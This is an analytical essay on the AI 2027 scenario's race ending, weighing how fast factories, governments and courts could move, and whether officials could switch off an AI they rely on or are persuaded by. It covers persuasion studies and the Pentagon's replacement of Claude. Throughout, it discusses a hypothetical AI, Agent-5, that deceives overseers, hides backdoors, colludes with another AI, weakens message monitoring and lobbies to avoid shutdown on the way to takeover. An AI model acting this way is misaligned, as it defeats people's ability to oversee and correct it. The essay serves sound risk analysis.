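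AI 2027 has factories avoid delays by going around the rules in special economic zones, where AI acts as central planner. Displaced workers move in for the pay, and Agent-5 directs each of them through a phone or augmented-reality glasses. In a footnote to the slowdown ending, which describes the same method, the AI is on a video call with every worker, explaining which piece to install where, while also on the phone to every supplier.

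The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Kokotajlo and Alexander on this in April 2025. Alexander said the fastest industrial conversion they could find was the American bomber programme of the Second World War, which took about three years to go from a decision to a bomber an hour. He called it "a comedy of errors" and thought a superintelligence with government backing might work three times faster. That gives the scenario's figure of about a year to reach a million robots a month. Alexander said Tesla already made about a quarter of that number in cars. Tesla delivered about 1.8 million cars in 2024, or 150,000 a month, so a million a month would be nearly seven times its output. But a humanoid robot is far smaller than a car, and AI 2027 puts the output of all American car factories at about a million a month.

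The bomber precedent is better than Alexander made it sound in that Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which reached a bomber an hour in 1944, was a new factory on farmland, much like the ones in the zones. It is worse in that Ford was copying an aircraft that had first flown in 1939, and still took three years, while Agent-5 would have to start with robots that nobody had mass-produced. Patel made a similar point, that the robots would be much more sophisticated than bombers, and Alexander replied that the wartime bomber factories were also much less sophisticated than today's car factories.

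The United States has also waived rules to speed up construction. In 2005 Congress gave the homeland security secretary the power to set aside any law that would delay building barriers on the border, and secretaries have since signed waivers covering dozens of laws at a time. The government can evidently set aside legal requirements in a day, but only after Congress has passed a statute like that one. AI 2027 doesn't say who authorises the zones or how long authorisation takes.

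Patel doubted more broadly whether intelligence can speed up an economy. Deep learning depended on chips that the video games industry had paid to develop, and he thought that a million superintelligences asked to cure cancer in the 1960s might have had to invent modern computing first. Alexander answered that the superintelligences would look for the route with the fewest bottlenecks. Kokotajlo then asked how long it would take, starting in early 2028, to build a robot economy that could keep running if every human died. Patel guessed around 2040, and Kokotajlo summarised their disagreement as ten years versus one.

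Alexander gave about a 20 per cent chance that things would move as fast as in the scenario. He conceded that, without an arms race, the AIs would be more likely to sit in their datacentre until somebody let them out. The speed of the factories therefore depends heavily on fear of China. If the President had accepted Beijing's offer of a pause in November 2027, there would have been much less reason for the zones.

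### The factory clock and the advice clock

The timing of the race ending depends on how soon the AI's robots, power plants and chip factories can run without people, and how soon the officials who could order a shutdown come to rely on the AI's judgement.

Nearly all the evidence for delay concerns things like the time factories need, but leaders can take advice from an AI without building anything. Congress, the cabinet and the roughly 40 four-star officers total about 600 people, and each needs only an account to start. People at the top of a government can also bypass procedures that slow everyone below them. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, which required no procurement programme. That March, senior American officials had discussed an imminent attack on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging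 app, and accidentally included a journalist.

The scenario is less convincing on classified work. Agent-5 has its own secure installations by December, about a month after it first exists, whereas American agencies have often taken a year or more to approve a new cloud service. But while waiting for approval, Agent-5 could still advise on everything unclassified, including whether to speed up the approval process.

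AI 2027 puts the loss of control at the end of December 2027, before it mentions any special economic zones, so its date depends on how quickly officials come to trust AI advice. Yet in the scenario, Agent-5 will be a trusted adviser to most senior officials "within a few months" of that December. If officials lose the will to act because they trust Agent-5, the scenario's own timeline puts the point of no return closer to the spring of 2028.

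The speed of the factory build-out determines how long Agent-5 has to keep that trust. Suppose, using an invented number, that officials have a 10 per cent chance each year of changing their minds and switching it off. The chance that they do so is 19 per cent over two years and 65 per cent over ten. If Patel's guess is right, Agent-5 would depend on people to run power stations and repair machines through the elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036. The yearly chance probably wouldn't stay constant, since Agent-5 could use the time to strengthen its position. But a slow build-out would still force it to keep up the deception for much longer, while people kept the physical means of stopping it. The best argument a critic can make from friction is that officials won over by December would have more chance to reverse course later, even though friction wouldn't prevent them from being won over.

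### How quickly governments are adopting AI

Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that hospitals and courts are the wrong places to look, because the most aggressive adopters set the pace. He cited one study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Much of this adoption happened without any institution deciding on it. In his view, the only adopters that matter much to the scenario are the AI companies, the government and the military.

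He reported a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $800 million. AI 2027 had forecast nothing similar until more than a year later.

The US government's use of generative AI has also grown quickly. The US Government Accountability Office found that 11 federal agencies went from 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 to 282 in 2024. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial chatbots, to about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors.

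Narayanan and Kapoor think figures like these are weak evidence of diffusion, because people can have access to a tool without relying on it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained its slower and more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They also pointed to an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Alexander's figure for the same profession was 76 per cent, which suggests that the answer depends a lot on how the question is worded.

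The government figures date from 2024 and 2025, so they probably understate current use. They support the claim that officials would get access to Agent-5 quickly and try it often. They don't measure whether a cabinet secretary would decide differently because of it, and the race ending depends on a few hundred people doing so. Alexander's best argument is that a general-purpose AI fits into an office as easily as a new member of staff does. Officials already know how to rely on a clever aide, so they would have less to learn than a hospital installing a sepsis predictor.

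### What fits into the window

AI 2027 assumes that the copies of Agent-5 think 200 times as fast as a person in the first half of 2028, so a century passes inside the collective in those six months (200 × 0.5 = 100 years). At that speed, a six-week court procedure takes about 23 years for the collective (200 × 6/52). In the autumn of 2027, the AIs run at 50 to 60 times human speed, and six weeks comes to six or seven years.

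Those years are less useful than they sound. A senator still reads and talks at the usual speed, and thinking faster doesn't bring a hearing forward. Agent-5 also has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions. It would arrive in court very well prepared, but 23 years of preparation for one hearing isn't 23 times as useful as one year. An early temporary order is far more useful than a final judgment, because if a judge orders OpenBrain to switch Agent-5 off for the six weeks, it gets none of those years.

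From the leak in October 2027 to the end of December is about two and a half months. At the slow edge of the authors' fivefold range for AI progress, the same stretch would last a little over a year. At the fast edge it would last about two weeks. The range applies only to the AIs. Courts and legislatures would keep to their ordinary pace, which is why a slower climb helps them so much. Some American precedents give an idea of what they could finish:

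| Procedure | Precedent | Time taken | Two and a half months | A year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order against a supplier | Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | 10 days | Fits | Fits |
| Interim court order | Anthropic's San Francisco case, 2026 | About 3½ weeks | Fits | Fits |
| Emergency law | USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | 45 days | Fits | Fits |
| Impeachment inquiry and Senate trial | Donald Trump, 2019–20 | 134 days | Too slow | Fits |
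| Full court ruling | Anthropic's San Francisco case, 2026 | Nearly 6 months | Too slow | Fits |
| Senate approval of a signed arms treaty | New START, 2010 | 8½ months | Too slow | Fits |
| Enforcing a contested subpoena | Don McGahn, 2019–21 | About 26 months | Too slow | Too slow |

The short window favours people who already want to act. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in 45 days because terrorists had just killed nearly 3,000 people, and a leaked memo about suspicious test results is unlikely to produce the same urgency. If the window were a year long, Congress could hold long hearings and still pass a law, a court could reach a full judgment, and the Senate could approve the pause that China offers in November. Federal elections come every two years, so the window would have about an even chance of including one.

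If the real deadline is the end of March 2028, when Agent-5 has had time to become a trusted adviser, institutions have about five and a half months even at the story's speed. That is long enough for an impeachment as quick as Trump's first, but slightly too short for a full court ruling. If the fivefold slowdown continued into 2028, the window would grow to about 27 months, long enough even for a dispute as slow as the one over the McGahn subpoena.

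### Later dates and earlier dates

The authors have moved their forecasts both later and earlier since publishing. In April 2025, the median dates for strong AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. In the joint essay Asterisk published that November, they were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. The forecasts moved earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding came forward to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project. By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group was somewhat more confident in its dates because it had improved its model and evidence.

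Coding automation is an earlier milestone than strong AGI, and the story reaches something close to it in March 2027. Kokotajlo's median is therefore about 15 months behind the story. If later events took as long as they do in AI 2027, the leak would come around January 2029 and the window would end that spring. A new president would take office in the middle of the crisis. They would have no earlier decision about the AI to defend, but might have few confirmed officials and little idea of what OpenBrain was doing.

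A later date also gives government departments more time to get used to weaker AIs. By 2029 they would have bought software, approved networks and trained staff, so they would probably adopt something like Agent-5 faster than they would in 2027. Critics who expect superintelligence to arrive later therefore can't assume that officials will still be new to AI by then.

### Friction on the side of those trying to stop an AI

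The veto points that slow an AI's spread also slow anyone trying to restrain it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that "decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism" have hobbled the American state. They had yet to see concrete federal action even where they agree with people who expect superintelligence, as on transparency and auditing. They also note that an attacker using AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it.

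Kapoor and Narayanan are writing about people misusing AI, and their remedy is resilience, or better defences spread across society. That takes time, because Congress has to find money and many agencies have to cooperate. They are wary of precautionary restrictions imposed by the executive alone, because such powers tend to grow and escape democratic control. Those worries are sensible in ordinary times, but an order from the executive is one of the few measures that could be completed in the two and a half months after the leak, and the President would have to give it before any harm had occurred. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution, but they want a stronger justification for it, and the safety team's evidence is circumstantial.

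Whether delay helps depends on what happens by default. In October 2027 Agent-4 is already running inside OpenBrain, so a committee that postponed its vote for more study would leave it running. But in 2028 generals have to approve Agent-5's entry into the armed forces, and the special economic zones and the treaty also need new approvals. A slow Pentagon or a stubborn state regulator would give some protection there, unless Agent-5 was also helping them process approvals faster.

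## Dependence: whether a government could switch off an AI it relies on

Slow approvals protect people only until officials deploy Agent-5. After that, withdrawing it means losing the work it does, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect officials to dread that loss. They write that within a few months of December 2027, the prospect of losing access will feel "as disabling as having to work without a laptop", combined with being abandoned by a best friend.

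This is a fairly modest claim about feelings. Someone who loses a laptop and a friend in the same week is miserable but keeps working. In February 2028, a cabinet secretary would have had Agent-5 for only about two months, after a career without it. Early that year, dependence would therefore mostly make officials reluctant to switch Agent-5 off, and it would take longer for them to become unable to cope without it.

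Whether reluctance would be enough to stop officials from switching off Agent-5 depends on what would be lost and who would lose it. They might need Agent-5 for work that nobody else can do, or that their staff no longer have the skills to do. They might also need the revenue and growth it brings, or have become attached to it.

### Work that nobody else can do

By the start of 2028, OpenBrain relies on Agent-5 for its research, and the government wants to use it to design weapons and launch cyberattacks on China. If the government switched it off, the United States would lose much of its lead. OpenBrain and the armed forces would notice the loss first, and everyone else would share the harm if a war followed.

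How much is lost by switching off an AI depends on what can replace it. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, goes back to an older model, Agent-3, and trains a more transparent AI called Safer-1. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70 times, and Safer-1 speeds it up 20 times. OpenBrain therefore loses about 50 months of research at the ordinary human pace for every month it uses Safer-1 instead of Agent-4. Its leaders accept that loss, but the AI they are giving up works inside one company, and no cabinet secretary has yet grown used to talking to it.

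In the race ending, going back to Agent-3 in November 2027 would be painful but not obviously reckless. DeepCent is three months behind, so it is roughly where OpenBrain was in August, when Agent-3 was OpenBrain's best model. The two countries would be about level for a while, and then China would pull ahead unless it stopped too, as its leader is offering to do. By mid-2028, going back would look much worse to an American general, because China has its own superhuman AI and is using it to rearm.

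The closest real case is the US military's use of Claude in the 2026 Iran war, which began a day after the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. Claude was the first AI model the Pentagon cleared for its classified networks. Palantir, a defence software company, had built it into the Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps commanders choose targets.

In January 2026, after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that the question made the Pentagon's leaders realise how much they relied on the model. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, worried that Anthropic might cut the military off during the next operation, and he took this concern to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. An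 official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because rival models were "just behind" in specialised government work.

On 27 February, President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, according to Fortune (2026). CBS News reported that the removal order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), commanders could ask for an exemption if "no viable alternative" existed. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in Iran.

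The people doing the work expected replacing Claude to take longer than six months. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, because its developers had used Claude to create many of the automated workflows. Some staff went back to searching large datasets with Excel. Others deliberately worked slowly, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to do the same in the hope that the two sides would settle.

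The deadline slipped by about a month. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. A March memo moved the date to 2 September, and a nearly identical memo in April restarted the 180-day period and moved it to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Contractors also had trouble working out where they used Claude, because software companies build on each other's products and don't always tell the customer.

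The replacement seems to have gone fairly smoothly. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that Maven had switched "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had obvious reasons to call it a success, but the Pentagon apparently replaced the only AI on its classified networks in about seven months, while fighting a war.

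Claude's limited job made it easier to replace. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no means of firing a weapon. A source close to Palantir said that replacing the model itself was simple, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. In the race ending, officials use Agent-5 in much the same way in December 2027, as an adviser with a video avatar. A year later it is directing the construction of weapons factories and the generals have accepted taking humans out of the loop, so Maven is a much better guide to December 2027 than to late 2028.

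### Skills that staff have lost

If an office lets an AI do its analysis, its staff may lose the skill to do it themselves. Switching off the AI would then make the work slower and worse. Staff would have to retrain, and the public would have to put up with the mistakes in the meantime.

Some Pentagon managers are already pushing staff towards relying on AI. One official told Vincent about a rule that nobody on the team could submit work without running it through AI at least once. The rule was meant to teach people a new skill, and it probably does, but it also means that nobody on the team regularly finishes work without AI.

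The best-known field study of lost skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. It looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced an AI for spotting growths in the bowel. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months afterwards, all done without AI assistance. The share in which the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

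The study wasn't randomised. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the later period (1,382, including those with AI), so fatigue may explain some of the fall. If the AI did cause the fall, three months of using it were enough to cut experienced doctors' detection rate by about a fifth. Cabinet members in the race ending have used Agent-5 for about that long by early spring 2028. But the Polish doctors could still do colonoscopies, and a Treasury that lost a fifth of its competence would also carry on, with some expensive errors.

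New staff are a bigger problem, because they may never learn the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), the Anthropic researchers Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not work significantly faster. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, they averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the widest gap on questions about finding and fixing errors.

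Finding errors is what a government would need people to do after withdrawing an AI it no longer trusted. But both studies measured people on narrow tasks over hours or months, so extending their results to the 20-odd months between the first cabinet-level access and late 2029 is guesswork. The safest conclusion is that lost skill would make switching off the AI unpleasant in early 2028 and could make it much harder in 2029, once many of the people who knew the old way of working had left or forgotten it.

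Replacing one AI with another raises a similar problem. Kahn expects people to keep checking for Claude's characteristic mistakes while its successor makes different ones. An official who returned to Agent-3 would at least have a system whose faults OpenBrain already knew.

### Revenue and growth

Tax revenue and GDP soar after Agent-5's public release in 2028, and the politicians it advises spend generously on people who have lost their jobs. Investors put trillions of dollars into the special economic zones. If the President then switched Agent-5 off, share prices would collapse and the Treasury would have to borrow heavily or cut the payments. Displaced workers would lose some of their income, although employers would want many of them back.

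Most of these costs arise after the point of no return. The economy is already booming in December 2027, but much of the boom comes from software and small AIs that Agent-5 designed. Those products could keep running without Agent-5 if people trusted them, but they would have good reason not to. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Agent-5 hid backdoors in the copies of itself that handle government secrets, so a sensible official would wonder what else it had hidden.

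A recent House investigation suggests that businesses would find it hard to drop an AI. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees warned that removing the models later would take years and cost billions, according to news coverage including *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

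The warning about years is based on a comparison with telecoms equipment. A House committee called the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE a threat in 2012, but small carriers kept buying from them because the equipment was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. For AI models themselves, the two chairmen write that replacement "can take months of work".

The companies' experience mostly supports the shorter figure. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, told investigators it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. Airbnb's Chinese models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Although this use is heavy, several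 American models could do the same work at a higher price.

Finding every place where a model is in use is harder. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an outside developer discovered it. The government cannot centrally switch off a model that thousands of companies have downloaded. Agent-5 is easier to stop in that respect because it runs in OpenBrain's datacentres. But everyone who depends on it would lose it on the same day, while companies can stop using Chinese models one at a time.

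### Attachment to the AI

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many paying customers protested that it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Critics had called one version of GPT-4o almost sycophantic.

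OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o again six months later. By then it had adjusted the personality of its newer models in response to the complaints, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. With around 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that could still be several hundred thousand. They protested again, partly because they found GPT-4o's successor cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This time OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February 2026, although developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

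Attachment therefore delayed the withdrawal by half a year but didn't prevent it. This gives some support to critics of the race ending, because users had to give up GPT-4o despite their attachment, though it was a far less charming companion than Agent-5. The comparison is also weak because the users who loved GPT-4o could only complain, while the decision belonged to OpenAI's executives, who wanted to retire it.

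The Pentagon's case is similar. Hegseth gave the order, and the burden fell on analysts and programmers several levels below him. One official told Reuters, in a report that Air Force Times carried, that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". In the race ending, the people who talk to Agent-5 for hours a day are cabinet members, generals and leading legislators. They would lose their own best adviser by switching it off. Nobody above them could make them do it, except that the President, who presumably has access too, could order a reluctant cabinet to give it up.

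This makes personal attachment more important than its tiny economic effect suggests. Switching off the AI might upset only a few hundred officials, but they are the people who would have to agree to a reversal, and their attachment would affect them while they could still bring one about. Growth and lost skills matter more later.

Presidents fairly often dismiss even close advisers, usually after losing confidence in them or tiring of them. In the scenario, Agent-5 takes care to give the president no reason to do either.

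### When organisations do give up what they rely on

Critics can point out that organisations abandon essential systems when the public is afraid or the law requires it. Before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, nuclear power provided nearly 30 per cent of Japan's electricity. By May 2012 every reactor in the country was offline, mostly because operators had stopped them for routine inspections and then couldn't get public consent to restart them. Utilities burned more imported gas and oil instead, and household electricity prices rose by about a quarter over the next few years. In the summer of 2011 the government also ordered large users around Tokyo and in the north-east to cut their peak demand by 15 per cent.

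Japan could do this because gas generates electricity as well as uranium does. The Pentagon also had roughly equivalent substitutes for Claude. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within hours of Claude's blacklisting, and xAI joined too. A government that drops an AI loses whatever that AI does better than the next best one, and it must also spend money and effort on switching. For Claude, the difference was small enough that Michael could boast that users preferred the replacement. DoorDash's estimate also assumes that another model can do the job.

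Having rival AIs available could change the race ending a good deal. In the three-company scenario by the AI Futures Project, the President can shut down Agent-4 because a nearly equal American AI is ready to take over. The real government has also moved toward having alternatives since its quarrel with Anthropic. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whichever company made it, and the White House drafted a memo in spring 2026 telling agencies to use several providers, according to Transformer. This counts against Kokotajlo's prediction that Washington wouldn't spread its military AI across suppliers. Washington did so during a war, without first having proof that its existing supplier was dangerous.

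But buying several models for Michael's reasons wouldn't protect anyone from Agent-5 for long. He wanted an alternative if a supplier refused a mission or its model fell behind. Officials who follow the second reason will move their work to whichever AI is best. When the best models perform about equally well, several companies keep getting work. If one is far better than the others, everybody ends up using it, and the contracts with its competitors go unused. A second supplier would protect against Agent-5 only if the Pentagon regularly gave it important work despite its worse results, which few generals would welcome.

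None of the real cases involved an AI that might resist removal. The Pentagon kept Claude running for months while it tested replacements, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for half a year while it improved the alternatives. DoorDash would presumably do something similar. Orderly replacements like these take six or seven months. One that started on 1 January 2028 would finish in July or August, but Agent-5 has complete control of OpenBrain's computing hardware by the middle of that year. The process would also give Agent-5 half a year's notice, which it could use to change somebody's mind or make itself harder to remove.

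A government that believed Agent-5 was misaligned would therefore have to go back to Agent-3 or human staff overnight, without the overlap that made the real replacements bearable. This would be disruptive in January 2028, but most offices would still have people who had done the work the previous autumn. Nobody has tested how a large government would manage, because the Pentagon never had to turn Claude off suddenly. A government could find out fairly easily by switching its AI off for one day a month to see what fails.

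A president unwilling to order a full shutdown of Agent-5 could restrict it instead. In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee initially restricts Agent-4 by locking the memory that half a million copies share. The copies then have to write to each other in English, and researchers use weaker AIs to check the messages for lies. Agent-4 keeps working, OpenBrain loses relatively little, and the evidence for a full shutdown emerges soon afterwards.

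Rationing Agent-5 would suit the politics of early 2028. The President could keep it off military networks and cut its 400,000 copies to a few thousand without taking the assistant away from any senator. But rationing would be a much weaker safeguard than it was against Agent-4. By then Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, and the older AIs that would have to read the messages are far less capable. Researchers might find nothing, and the officials who still consulted Agent-5 every day could lift the limits at any time.

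## Persuasion: whether the AI could talk institutions out of acting

A president who limited the use of Agent-5 in early 2028 would probably keep taking its advice, and so would most of the people who had to maintain the limits. How long the limits lasted would depend partly on how good Agent-5 was at changing these people's minds.

Kokotajlo and colleagues are "intentionally not claiming" that a superintelligent AI could convince any human of anything. They think it might, but they aren't sure such persuasion would work on a typical person, so they left it out. Instead, Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics extremely well. It gives better advice than any human lobbyist and reacts faster to events. It also argues that OpenBrain's AIs are safe, which many important people already believe, while those people have voters, jobs and China to worry about.

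AI 2027 adds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skill of "a typical corporate lobbyist". If that is right, doubting superhuman persuasion isn't enough reason to reject the race ending.

### What a lobbyist could manage

The claim holds up fairly well for the autumn of 2027. Agent-5 doesn't exist yet when the Oversight Committee votes in October. In November, OpenBrain's human leaders talk the President out of a treaty with a one-line argument. A committee that has just chosen to race needs little encouragement to give its best AI more autonomy. The special economic zones don't require much persuasion either, since companies win exemptions from regulation all the time. When the zones spread around the world in late 2029, the early investors are already trillionaires, which Kokotajlo and colleagues say makes the zones an easy sell.

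The generals are harder to persuade because they have to believe both that China is building terrifying weapons and that the answer is to take humans out of the loop. People have believed exaggerated claims about a rival's weapons before, without any help from AI. In the late 1950s, US Air Force intelligence and its allies in Congress warned that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The United States was actually ahead, and in September 1961 American intelligence used new satellite photographs to cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

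A lobbyist could therefore probably get the new weapons funded. Persuading officers to give up their authority over those weapons would be harder, though a real Chinese buildup, which the story includes, would help a great deal. Belief in the missile gap also ended because the photographs came from a source that the people raising the alarm didn't control. But in the race ending, Agent-5 offers to process the military's intelligence, among other things.

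No lobbyist could secure the 2029 treaty. A good one could help sell an arms deal to two frightened governments, but this treaty requires each government to trust Consensus-1, which no human can fully check, and to do so jointly with a country it suspected a year earlier of planning a nuclear first strike. Securing the treaty takes a secret bargain with the Chinese AI and a design that fools both sides' experts. The claim about the lobbyist holds only if "political skill" excludes technical deception, which Agent-5 also uses on the Oversight Committee.

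Permission to expand into inhabited land would normally be the hardest to get. The British government first backed a third runway at Heathrow Airport in 2003, and nobody has built it yet. By early 2030, though, Consensus-1 hardly needs to persuade anyone, because people know they would lose a fight with the AIs and the institutions that might refuse are thoroughly captured.

The comparison also leaves out Agent-5's position. A senator gives a lobbyist half an hour, knows who is paying the lobbyist, and also hears from the other side. Agent-5 works more like a chief of staff. Officials talk to it for hours a day and can ask it what to make of a lobbyist they have just met. Even a mediocre lobbyist would do well with that much access and trust, so the claim is more believable than it first sounds, but only because officials already trust Agent-5.

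### Argument, evidence and favours

Agent-5 influences officials in three ways. It changes their beliefs by argument, as it does with the generals. It controls what evidence they see, by producing reassuring results for the committee and playing down arguments for anything against its interests. It also trades favours. In one example from AI 2027, it tells a politician that a certain senator wants something and might support the politician's agenda if the two worked together.

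The persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly test arguments. A few test slanted or flattering advice, which is part of the second route. None of those discussed here tests favours, and an experiment that measures opinions would miss their effect, because a senator who gets a robot factory for her state can vote for the zones while still distrusting AI. Agent-5 also has its clearest structural advantage in arranging favours, since it advises both parties to the bargain and knows what each would accept.

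### Experiments on argument

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Nineteen AI models argued for set positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. One of the most persuasive models, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, raised agreement by 11.8 points more than in a control group. In a follow-up to the first experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

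Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Packing the conversation with facts, or claims that sounded like facts, worked better, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points, so a thousandfold increase would add about five if the trend held. That trend doesn't point towards irresistible persuasion, though a superintelligence might discover methods that nobody has tried.

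Until recently, it was unclear whether AI is more persuasive than humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found no significant difference overall, though the results depended heavily on the model, the topic and the design of the conversation.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then set AI against much stronger opponents. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the issues, did paid research in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the results for opinions on British policy, in points out of 100. The first column of figures compares people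 who talked to each group with people who had a neutral chat.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion | How much further AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up.

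Most of the effect had worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This fading matters less in the race ending than it would in an election campaign, because officials talk to Agent-5 every day and the effect has little time to wear off.

When a committee splits 6 to 4, persuading a few members is enough to change the outcome. Among participants who began by opposing a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, against 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. If the same rates applied to the four committee members who voted against Agent-4, AI would persuade about two of them and a human about one. Members who had read the safety team's memo would probably be harder to persuade. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people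 who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0).

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to sign an order. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a short conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while it produced signatures mainly among existing supporters.

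This pattern suits Agent-5 fairly well. It needs approval from officials who already want to beat China, and they are easier to persuade than the frightened officials, who only need to do nothing.

The conditions in these experiments were very different from those in a cabinet meeting. Experts served only as persuaders, and their targets were paid survey participants with at most a small bonus at stake. Nobody argued the other side. Real officials have staff, rivals and a professional suspicion of anyone who wants something. Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors also warn that AI's advantage over human strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. In AI 2027, that limit could work in the AI's favor, because by the spring of 2028 officials know and trust Agent-5, while the worried safety researcher is a stranger to them.

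### Slanted advice in everyday use

Agent-5 is supposed to be subtle, so a field experiment on covert persuasion is more relevant here than debating contests. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 American voters use a chatbot as an everyday assistant for eight weeks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary assistant for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

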